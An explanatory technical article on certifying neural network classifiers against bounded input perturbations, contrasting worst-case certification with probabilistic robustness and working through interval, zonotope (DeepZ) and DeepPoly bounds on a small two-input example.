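# Certifying neural network predictions over bounded perturbation regions, and how probabilistic robustness differs

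## Classifiers, small perturbations and two questions about them

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph as a cat or a truck, or a piece of code as malware or harmless software. It can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still change its answer when someone alters the input by an amount too small to see. Researchers assess a network's sensitivity to such changes in two ways. Some try to prove that a prediction stays the same under every change in a specified set, and they call such a proof a certificate. Others treat the change as random and ask how often the prediction stays the same, a quantity known as probabilistic robustness.

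Both lines of work examine whether a classifier's labels are stable, not whether they are correct. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains that nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, which is why people train a network to do it. Stability is easy to write down. If a photograph shows a cat, a very slightly brighter copy does too, so the two should get the same label. But a network can pass every such test and still be consistently wrong.

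### From an image to a prediction

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of colour pictures in ten classes, is a convenient example. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and Krizhevsky, who distributes the dataset, stores it as 3,072 values, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue. A classifier's only input is a vector x of these values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. It outputs ten scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks end with a step called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never affects the prediction and one can work with the raw scores.

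The network alternates two operations between input and output. In an affine layer, each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. A first layer of 100 such neurons that takes a CIFAR-10 image as input has 307,200 weights and 100 biases. Training sets these values, and they stay fixed afterwards. The results then pass through an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Albarghouthi's smallest example has one affine neuron and one ReLU neuron and computes max(0, 2x + 1), so an input of 1 gives 3 and an input of −1 gives 0.

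ReLUs make these networks both useful and hard to analyze. A stack of affine layers without them is equivalent to a single affine function, for which the worst small change to the input follows directly from the weights. A ReLU between layers either passes a neuron's value on or replaces it with zero. The network behaves like one affine function until a neuron switches between these two states, then like a different one, and k neurons allow up to 2^k combinations of states.

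The margin of a prediction is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If an image scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.9. When the image is altered, the margin is still computed for "cat", the original prediction. If "cat" drops to 3.6 and "dog" rises to 3.7, the margin is −0.1 and the prediction has changed. The prediction holds while the margin is positive, and a tie counts as a failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses the same quantity with its sign reversed, so there a value of zero or above marks a failure.

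### What counts as a small change

A perturbation is a vector d added to the input x, giving x + d. Most papers measure its size with the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry of d. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of d, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For d = (1, 2), the L∞ norm is 2 and the L2 norm is √5, about 2.24.

The ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, and its shape depends on the norm. An L∞ ball is a box, in which each of the 3,072 values can change by up to ε independently of the others. With ε = 0.03, each value can change by a little under 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An L2 ball is round, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the rest.

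In 3,072 dimensions, L2 and L∞ balls differ more than a drawing on paper suggests. The corners of the L∞ ball of radius 0.03 lie at an L2 distance of 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.66, from the centre. An L2 ball that contains this box also contains images in which two of the values have changed from 0 to 1. Albarghouthi makes a similar point with a handwritten 7 to which one bright dot has been added. The altered image is at distance 1 from the original in both norms, but the L∞ ball of radius 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images, which are plainly not sevens.

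Any statement about robustness needs a perturbation region, the fixed set of changed inputs that the statement covers. Norm balls are the common choice, largely because they are easy to describe. Rotating a picture by a few degrees preserves its content but can change many pixel values by a large amount, so a small norm ball may not contain the rotated picture.

### Adversarial examples, and what a failed attack proves

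Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the problem to wide attention in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a numerical optimiser to look for the smallest change to an image, in the L2 norm, that would make a trained network give a different label while every pixel stayed in its valid range. They found one for every sample they tried. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarises the surprising results. On some datasets, including the large photograph collection ImageNet, the altered images looked identical to the originals. The same altered image often fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data. Even shallow models with no hidden layers were vulnerable. Such an input is now called an "adversarial example". In verification, it is a counterexample, a point in the perturbation region at which the prediction changes.

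An attack is a search for a counterexample, usually guided by gradients. It starts at or near the original image, computes how the network's loss (or its margin) responds to each pixel, moves all the pixels a small step to raise the loss (or lower the margin), brings the result back into the perturbation region if it has left, and repeats. A successful attack proves that the region contains a counterexample, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and see the wrong label.

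A failed attack is only weak evidence that the region contains no misclassified input. The search has visited perhaps a few hundred points of a region that contains far too many to check. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives the count for the 784-pixel greyscale digits of the MNIST dataset: allowing just two values per pixel already gives 2^784 images, a number with 237 digits. The search can also get stuck at a local minimum where the input is still classified correctly, or fail because the gradients are uninformative. Some proposed defences make them so, on purpose or by accident.

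This has been a practical problem for the field. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observed that few defences had withstood attacks adapted to them, and that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines a defence on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, succeeded on at most 52% of the images, while an attack designed for this defence succeeded on more than 85%. AutoAttack had therefore missed existing counterexamples for roughly a third of the images. The same work warns that attack code has bugs too, and recommends saving the altered images to disk and testing them against the original defence with a separate script.

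*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to detect very weak attacks: modify the defended network so that it certainly has an adversarial example, then run the original attack on the modified version. An attack that misses this planted example should not be trusted on the original network. An attack that finds it may still miss others that occur naturally, so ruling out adversarial examples requires an argument that covers the whole region at once.

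### "Any" and "how likely"

Here are the two questions about a prediction and a set of small changes:

- Does any perturbation in this set change the prediction?
- How likely is a random perturbation to change it?

The first question has a yes-or-no answer. It requires only a network, an input and a perturbation region, and one counterexample in the region decides the answer, however isolated it is. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, groups it with two related questions that also concern extremes: how large the region can grow before it contains a counterexample, and which point in the region gives the network's highest loss.

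The answer to the second question is the violation probability, a number between 0 and 1 that is defined only once the distribution of the random perturbation is specified. An isolated bad point may contribute almost nothing to this probability. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the corresponding goal as robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations".

A network that withstands random noise can still fail under deliberate changes, so the answer to one question does not settle the other. In Szegedy and colleagues' first experiments, optimised changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel made one digit classifier err every time. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 1.7 times as large, caused no errors. Their explanation was that adversarial examples sit in small pockets of the input space, which random sampling around an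 image rarely hits.

Newer measurements show the same gap on bigger networks. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained without any special defence. It classified 94.85% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.0%. Under random noise drawn uniformly with a radius of 0.03, it kept the correct label 97.64% of the time. The benchmark counts attack accuracy over all test images and noise accuracy only over those the network originally got right, but that difference can't account for a gap of this size. The choice of noise also matters. At a nominal size of 0.1, the same network kept the correct label 61.65% of the time under uniform noise and 44.2% under Gaussian noise.

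This also happens with defended networks. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, include a CIFAR-10 network trained on examples generated by a crude one-step attack. Its accuracy was 0.01% against a stronger, iterative attack, but its probabilistic robustness was 88.88% against random noise at scale 0.1. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the second might well deploy a network that would look worthless from the first.

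### A network small enough to work by hand

A method is hard to follow on a network with 3,072 inputs, so a network that fits on one line is a more helpful example. Singh and colleagues explain their certifier, DeepPoly, on an imaginary image with two pixels, each ranging over [−1, 1]. The network below uses their first layer and simplifies the rest.

Take a fixed input with two entries, and let d1 and d2 be the changes to them, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. The perturbation region is then a square, the L∞ ball of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). The first layer computes d1 + d2 and d1 − d2 and applies ReLU to both. (The fixed input does not appear, because the biases can be chosen to cancel it.) There are two classes. The score of class A is a constant c, greater than zero, and the score of class B is the sum of the two ReLU outputs. The margin of class A is therefore

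m = c − ReLU(d1 + d2) − ReLU(d1 − d2).

With no perturbation both ReLUs receive 0 and return 0, so the margin is c and the network predicts A. Three other points give a feel for the function:

| d1 | d2 | ReLU(d1 + d2) | ReLU(d1 − d2) | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | c − 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | c − 2 |

In the second row both sums are negative, so both neurons output zero and the perturbation has no effect. In the last two rows both neurons pass their values on and the margin falls. The point (1, 0.5) is in the square, but its L2 norm is about 1.12, so a claim about the L2 ball of radius 1 would not cover it.

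If c = 1.5, the margin at (1, 0.5) is −0.5, so the network switches to class B and the point is a counterexample. If c = 3, all four margins in the table are positive, but the rest of the square is still unchecked.

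## What it means to certify a prediction over a region

Let f(x) be the class that a network predicts for an input x, and let R(x) be the perturbation region around x. The prediction is locally robust over R(x) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in R(x).

A certifier (or verifier) is a program that looks for a proof of this statement, called a certificate. The prediction is the same throughout the region exactly when the smallest value of the margin m over R(x) is greater than zero. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) therefore reduces the problem to finding the sign of this minimum. A certifier does not need the minimum's exact value, because a lower bound above zero proves the statement and a single point where m is zero or negative disproves it.

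### The example network, solved exactly

The two-input network from the previous section is small enough to find the minimum by hand. Let d1 and d2 each range from −r to r, so that the region is the L∞ ball of radius r. The margin of class A is m = c − ReLU(d1 + d2) − ReLU(d1 − d2), and it is smallest where the two ReLU outputs have the largest total. There are three cases:

- If d1 ≥ |d2|, neither sum is negative. Both ReLUs pass their inputs on, d2 cancels, and the total is 2·d1, which is at most 2r.
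- If d1 ≤ −|d2|, neither sum is positive and the total is 0.
- Otherwise one sum is positive and the other negative. The total is d1 + |d2|, which is again at most 2r.

The margin is smallest at the point (r, 0), where it equals c − 2r. So the prediction is constant exactly when r is below c/2. At r = c/2 the two classes tie, which counts as a failure.

With c = 2.5 and r = 1, the smallest margin is 0.5, so the prediction holds on the whole square. With the same c and r = 1.5, the smallest margin is −0.5, and (1.5, 0) is a counterexample. For the case left open earlier, c = 3 and r = 1, the same formula gives a smallest margin of 1, so the network predicts A everywhere in the square.

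### Inside, outside and on the edge

The definition gives every point in the region the same weight, so a failing input counts the same whether it is a plausible photograph or static that no camera would record.

If c = 2 and the square is replaced with a disc, the L2 ball of radius 1, the example network fails at exactly one point. The two ReLU outputs sum to 2 only at (1, 0), where the classes tie, and the margin is positive everywhere else in the disc. A single point has no area, so a random draw from the disc would hit it with probability zero, but no sound certifier can certify this prediction. The probability is zero only because the failure is a tie. The scores change continuously with the input, so if the margin at some point of a disc or box is strictly negative, a patch of neighbouring points fails too, though that patch can be extremely small.

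A certificate proves nothing about inputs outside the region. With c = 2.5 and r = 1.24, the smallest margin in the square is 0.02, so the certificate is valid. At (1.26, 0), the margin is −0.02 and the network predicts B, but this does not contradict the certificate because the point is outside the square.

This has caused trouble in an annual contest where research groups run their certifiers on shared problems. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that one tool could prove a property while another returned a point slightly outside the region, and the judges might have had to accept both answers. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly in the region. The organisers still allow an error of 0.0001 in the network's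 outputs because different software rounds differently, but a counterexample that needs this allowance cannot overturn another tool's proof.

### A certificate can protect a wrong answer

The formal definition does not include the true label. If the example input belongs to class B, the proof for c = 2.5 and r = 1 still holds, and the network is provably wrong on the whole square. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that certifying correctness would require access to the true label when the network is in use, which no current method comes close to providing. Researchers know the labels of test images and can check correctness there, so they usually count only predictions that are both correct and certified.

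A certificate also covers only the region around one input. No useful classifier can be robust around every possible input. Suppose a picture of a cat is changed into a picture of a truck in steps smaller than ε. If every image along the way were robust at radius ε, no step could change the prediction, and the cat and the truck would get the same label. Any broader claim must therefore exclude inputs near the boundaries between classes. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes network designers' goal as robustness in all the "relevant" balls, and someone has to decide which balls are relevant.

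In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy against any adversary limited to changes of size ε. The bound is the share of the whole input population on which the network is both correct and certified. It holds if inputs with different true labels are always at least 2ε apart and the true label never changes within ε of an input. A test set only estimates this share, with the usual sampling error.

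Mangal and colleagues also describe running the certifier on each input as it arrives and returning no prediction when certification fails. Even if an image has already been tampered with, it gets the same prediction as the original when the certificate holds at radius ε and the tampering was no larger than ε, because the original then lies inside the certified ball.

### How far and how bad

A certifier checks whether the prediction is constant within a given radius ε, but people often want to know how large the radius can be before the prediction changes. Balls around the same point are nested, so a proof at radius 0.1 also covers radius 0.05, and a counterexample at 0.05 also rules out 0.1. This makes binary search possible. As *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes, one runs the certifier at a middle radius and discards the half of the range that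 the result settles.

The certified radius is the largest radius proved in this way. It can be much smaller than the true limit, which Brau and colleagues identify with the distance from the input to the nearest decision boundary. In the example with c = 2.5, every radius below 1.25 is safe, but a certifier that proved r = 1 and then ran out of time would report a certified radius of 1.

Training methods often use a third quantity, the worst loss in the region. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. If the correct class gets 0.4 and two other classes get 0.3 each, the prediction is right and the loss is 0.92. If the correct class gets 0.45 and another class gets 0.55, the prediction is wrong but the loss is lower, at 0.80. So the point with the worst loss need not be a counterexample, even when the region contains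 one. A worst loss below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) does guarantee that the prediction is right throughout the region, since the correct class then has more than half the probability everywhere. Kaulen and colleagues note that an attack finds a value at or below the true worst loss, while a certifier's bound is at or above it.

### Sound and complete certifiers

A certifier can return a proof, a counterexample or no verdict. It is sound if it never certifies a prediction that can change within the region, so a certifier that never returns a verdict is sound but useless. It is complete if, given enough time, it answers every query with a proof or a counterexample.

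*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats soundness as a requirement for every formal method, and incompleteness as a tradeoff that many tools make for speed and full automation. An incomplete tool may fail to prove a true property, which leads to a false alarm if the user takes that failure as a defect in the network. The review adds that some tools are sound only for an idealised program that computes with exact real numbers, without the rounding that occurs on a computer.

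SobolBox, a 2026 competition entrant, samples the region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that a property holds if none of them violates it. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Like the failed attacks discussed earlier, they are based on a search that found no violation.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certifier proves that the prediction holds throughout a stated region. Accuracy under attack is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a chosen set of attacks finds no counterexample in that region. Certified accuracy can be lower than the true robust accuracy on the test set because a certifier may miss a proof, and accuracy under attack can be higher because an attack may miss a counterexample. The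 denominator also needs checking, since Bosman, Berger and colleagues note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that some papers leave out inputs that the network misclassifies even without perturbation.

The gap can be large enough to make a ranking uncertain. Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks on 10,000 test images each, at ε = 2/255 and with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

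| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher. But images that timed out may still be robust. If all of them were, the wider network would have the higher robust accuracy, 74.61% to 72.62%. The figures therefore show which network is easier to certify within the time limit, but not which is more robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explicitly aims to narrow this kind of interval between certified accuracy and the highest possible robust accuracy.

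### Regions other than balls

The definition does not require the region to be a norm ball. A region can allow some inputs to change and hold the rest fixed, as in the queries of *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025). It can also give each pixel its own interval, which produces a box with sides of different lengths.

Mangal and colleagues cite work that handles rotations, which a small norm ball may miss, by bounding the angle instead of the pixel values. The region is then a short interval of angles, such as −5 to 5 degrees, and the certifier treats the rotation as part of the function it analyses.

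Boxes can also stand in for more complicated sets. In the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, a network recognises indoor objects while a robot's camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The benchmark's designers compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement and give the certifier these ranges as a box. The box contains every real view, so a certificate covers them all. It also contains combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces, so a counterexample in the box may never occur in the room.

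Text must first be converted to numbers, because adding 0.01 to a word makes no sense. Albarghouthi represents each word by a number and takes the interval from the lowest to the highest number among its synonyms. The safeNLP benchmark in the competition works with whole sentences. Its designers generate rewordings of a sentence, including misspellings and paraphrases, convert each into an embedding (here, a list of 30 numbers that represents its meaning), and draw the smallest box around them. Unlike the MetaRoom box, this one can miss cases that matter, because a paraphrase that nobody generated may have an embedding outside the box, where the certificate does not apply.

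### Who chooses ε

In published work, whoever designs the test usually chooses ε, often to suit the test. For one competition benchmark of image classifiers, the designers set ε to 1/255, then removed nearly all the images that an attack could break and those that a simple certifier could already prove robust. The designers of a power-grid benchmark adjusted the size of the perturbation according to whether a standard attack easily found a counterexample. This is a sensible way to produce problems of the right difficulty, but it gives a user of the network no reason to care about the chosen radius.

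Bosman and colleagues object that fixing ε in advance requires expert knowledge that may not exist yet, and that it hides how much perturbation each input can tolerate. They propose estimating the largest safe radius for every input and reporting the distribution. This avoids choosing ε too early, but someone still has to decide which radii are large enough.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) recounts the argument that a change smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, the precision of an ordinary image file, cannot alter what a picture shows. This gives a safe but very small choice of ε, the radius of the region. The distance between classes sets an upper limit on ε. If two images with different true labels are less than 2ε apart, the image halfway between them lies in both regions, so no classifier can keep the correct label throughout both. For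 pixel values from 0 to 1 in the L∞ norm, this rules out ε = 0.5, because a uniformly grey image is then in every region.

Even well below that limit, a region can contain pictures that people would label differently from the original. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) examines a radius of 16/255, which is commonly used for ImageNet. In its example, an attack of that size removes the kerbs from a photograph of a bobsled and adds faint images to the white background.

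Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, took a network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST digits at ε = 0.4 and searched the perturbation regions for images that people would read as a different digit. An automated method produced 100 images, and one of the researchers edited another 50 by hand. Forty people labelled the images. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The network matched the labellers' verdict on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof behind the 87% figure is mathematically correct, but it shows only that the network keeps the original label, which is wrong for images that now show a different digit.

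A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original classification task. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any image by picking the nearest example. Mangal and colleagues consider using a second neural network to judge whether two images look alike, but reject this for certification because an adversary could fool both networks at once.

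They instead defend small norm balls as a minimum requirement, which seems right as long as ε is small enough that everyone would agree all the images in the ball show the same thing. Any counterexample is then an error, and a certificate for a correct prediction rules out every such error around that input. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, neither conclusion is safe, because a network that changes its answer inside the ball may be classifying the digit correctly.

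## Bounding the outputs with intervals, zonotopes and DeepPoly

Many fast certifiers look for a positive lower bound on the margin using abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for proving facts about ordinary programs. The certifier runs the network on a set of inputs instead of a single input. It starts with a set that contains the perturbation region, computes a set that contains everything the first layer can produce from it, and repeats this for each layer up to the scores. If the margin is positive at every point of the final set, the prediction can't change.

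The exact set of reachable values soon becomes too complicated to store, so certifiers enclose it in a simple shape, such as a box. The shape is a relaxation, meaning it contains every value the layer can take and usually some that it can't.

### Why this is sound, and why it can fail

Call the layers of the network f₁ to f_L, and let S₀ be a set that contains the perturbation region R(x). For each layer the certifier has a rule, called an abstract transformer, that turns the current set into the next one, so that S₀ leads to S₁, S₁ to S₂, and so on. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, define a transformer as sound if the new set contains the layer's output for every point of the old set. The proof that the whole method is sound then takes three lines:

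- Every x′ in R(x) lies in S₀.
- If the values entering layer i lie in the set before it, the values leaving layer i lie in Sᵢ.
- So the scores for x′ lie in S_L, and if the margin is positive throughout S_L, it is positive for x′.

If the margin is zero or negative somewhere in S_L, the prediction may still be constant on the whole region, because S_L can contain points that no input in the region produces. The certifier then has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it returns no verdict.

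In a ReLU network, much of the difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose input can be either negative or positive within the region. Suppose a neuron's input z ranges over [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always returns zero. Both cases are affine, so a certifier can treat them exactly. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU's graph bends inside the range, and the certifier has to enclose the graph in a simpler shape.

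### Intervals

The simplest method keeps one lower and one upper bound for every neuron, so each set is a box. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, the certifier takes the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the upper bound. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example network, d1 and d2 range over [−1, 1] when r = 1. The two ReLUs have inputs (pre-activations) z1 = d1 + d2 and z2 = d1 − d2, and outputs y1 and y2. Both z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 2], so y1 and y2 lie in [0, 2] and their sum is at most 4. The margin c − y1 − y2 is therefore at least c − 4. For c = 3.5 this bound is −0.5, so the interval method can't certify the prediction. The true maximum of the sum is 2, so the smallest margin is 1.5.

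Each range is exact, and the error comes entirely from combining them. The first pre-activation reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where the second is 0. The box does not capture the dependence between the two neurons, which share their inputs, so it includes the impossible case in which both equal 2.

Intervals are still useful because they need little compute. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites work in which researchers trained networks directly against interval bounds. These bounds are loose on most networks, but careful training against them reached the best certified accuracy of its time because it produces networks on which loose bounds are good enough.

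### Zonotopes: AI2 and DeepZ

A zonotope is a set that partly preserves how neurons depend on shared inputs. The certifier writes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols ε1, ε2, …, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Neurons that contain the same symbol must use the same value for it. Adding and scaling these expressions is exact, so affine layers lose no precision. In the example, d1 = ε1 and d2 = ε2, and the pre-activations are z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2.

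AI2, which Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, applied zonotopes to neural networks, but its rule for the ReLU relied on a general-purpose operation for merging zonotopes that was slow and imprecise. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced this rule with a formula made for the ReLU and called the resulting certifier DeepZ. For an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u], DeepZ sets

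y = λz + μ + μ·ε_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The new noise symbol ε_new accounts for the error. On a graph of y against z, the formula describes a parallelogram that lies between two lines of slope λ and contains the ReLU's graph. Other slopes between 0 and 1 also give sound parallelograms, but Singh and colleagues prove that λ gives the smallest area, −ul.

For the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5. The two outputs are

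y1 = 0.5(ε1 + ε2) + 0.5 + 0.5·ε3,

y2 = 0.5(ε1 − ε2) + 0.5 + 0.5·ε4.

When DeepZ adds them, ε2 cancels and the sum is ε1 + 1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4. Its largest value is 3, which improves on the interval bound of 4. Its smallest value is −1, which is worse than the interval bound of 0. A sum of two ReLU outputs is never negative, but the parallelogram extends below zero because its upper and lower sides are parallel.

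DeepZ adds a noise symbol for every unstable neuron and has to propagate all of these symbols through the later layers. A larger ε makes more neurons unstable, so DeepZ also gets slower as the perturbation region grows.

### DeepPoly

DeepPoly drops the requirement that the upper and lower lines be parallel. For each neuron it stores two linear bounds in terms of earlier neurons and two numerical bounds, l and u. The linear bounds capture how neurons depend on each other, while l and u determine which ReLUs are unstable and where to draw their lines.

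For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the straight line through the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is sound because ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above a segment joining two of its points. For the lower line, any y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is sound, because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. DeepPoly uses only α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1, so DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and y ≥ z otherwise.

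For l = −1 and u = 3, DeepZ's parallelogram has area 3 and DeepPoly's triangle has area 2. The smallest convex shape containing the graph has area 1.5, but it needs both lower lines at once. Singh and colleagues keep only one because, if an expression contains p such neurons with positive weights, two lower lines for each would produce 2^p lower bounds.

DeepPoly computes the numerical bounds by back-substitution. It starts with the expression to be bounded and replaces each neuron with a linear bound in terms of earlier neurons, until only the network's inputs are left. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. For a lower bound, it does the opposite.

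In the example, the upper line for each ReLU is z/2 + 1. The upper bound on the sum follows in three steps:

1. Replace the ReLU outputs with their upper lines: y1 + y2 ≤ z1/2 + z2/2 + 2.
2. Replace the pre-activations with their definitions: (d1 + d2)/2 + (d1 − d2)/2 + 2 = d1 + 2.
3. Replace d1 with its largest value, 1, which gives 3.

The improvement over intervals comes from the second step, where d2 cancels. If DeepPoly stopped after the first step and used the numerical bound of 2 for z1 and z2, it would get 4 again. Singh and colleagues mention that stopping early saves time on large networks but gives looser bounds. Full back-substitution for one neuron takes time proportional to n²L, where n is the size of the largest layer and L is the number of layers.

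With c = 3.5, the margin is at least 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, so DeepPoly certifies the prediction where intervals failed. With c = 2.5, its bound is −0.5 and it returns no verdict, although the smallest margin is actually 0.5. All the bounds scale with the size of the square, which makes it easy to compare certified radii as well:

| Method | Bound on the ReLU sum, r = 1 | Margin bound, c = 3.5 | Margin bound, c = 2.5 | Radii it can certify, c = 2.5 |
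|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | below 0.625 |
| DeepZ | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | below 0.833 |
| DeepPoly | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | below 0.833 |
| Exact answer | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | below 1.25 |

When several output scores vary, bounding the difference between two scores can give a tighter result than bounding each score separately. Singh and colleagues' own example has two further ReLUs and two output scores. DeepPoly finds that the first score lies in [1, 5.5] and the second in [0, 2], and subtracting these ranges gives a lower bound of only −1 on the margin. But both scores include the same neuron's output, which cancels when DeepPoly starts its back-substitution from the difference between the scores. The lower bound then rises to 1, which proves that the prediction is constant. DeepPoly therefore directly bounds the difference between the predicted class's score and each of the other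 scores.

### The slope of the lower line: CROWN and α-CROWN

CROWN, which another group published in 2018, is closely related to DeepPoly. Salman and colleagues place these certifiers in one framework, where they differ mainly in the lower line. In DeepZ and a method called Fast-Lin, the lower line has the same slope as the upper one. In CROWN and DeepPoly, its slope can differ from the upper line's and is chosen separately for each neuron, which usually gives better results.

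A small area is only a rule of thumb, because the best slope depends on what the later layers do with the neuron. Suppose the margin is ReLU(z) − z/2 + 0.5, with z between −2 and 2. This equals |z|/2 + 0.5, so it is never below 0.5. With the lower line y ≥ 0, the bound is 0.5 − z/2, which falls to −0.5 at z = 2. With y ≥ z, it is 0.5 + z/2, which falls to −0.5 at z = −2, so DeepPoly fails to certify the prediction with either line. DeepZ uses a slope of one half here, which gives a bound of exactly 0.5 and would certify the prediction, so DeepPoly isn't always more precise than DeepZ.

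α-CROWN, a later extension of CROWN, treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and improves them by gradient steps, much as one trains a network, with the certified bound as the quantity to raise. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the search can stop at any point without risking a false proof. It costs extra time, because each step requires another pass through the network.

Adjusting the slopes doesn't help with the two-neuron example. The margin subtracts both ReLU outputs, so a lower bound on it uses only their upper lines. Those lines have no free slope, so the bound on the sum stays at 3.

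### The original experiments

The experiments in the papers that introduced DeepZ and DeepPoly used the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and L∞ balls of various sizes. They are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much each change of shape helped.

Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with AI2 and Fast-Lin on a small MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons. DeepZ certified the same number of predictions as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster, while AI2 was slower and clearly less precise. They also tested DeepZ on convolutional networks. On the largest, which had 88,500 hidden neurons, it certified 97% of the MNIST images at ε = 0.1, taking an average of 133 seconds per image. On a network with 34,688 neurons, it certified 97% at ε = 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. All of these networks were trained with DiffAI, which itself uses abstract interpretation, so they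 were unusually easy to certify.

For DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues kept only the images that each network classified correctly. The gains over DeepZ were largest on fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the entire previous layer:

| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,810 neurons | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, 4,106 neurons | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
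| MNIST, sigmoid activations | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh activations | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,810 neurons | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, 7,178 neurons | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth, S-shaped activation functions. DeepZ has to enclose the curve between two parallel lines, with a slope no greater than the curve's slope at either end of the input range. DeepPoly can use a steeper line on one side when the whole input range lies to one side of zero.

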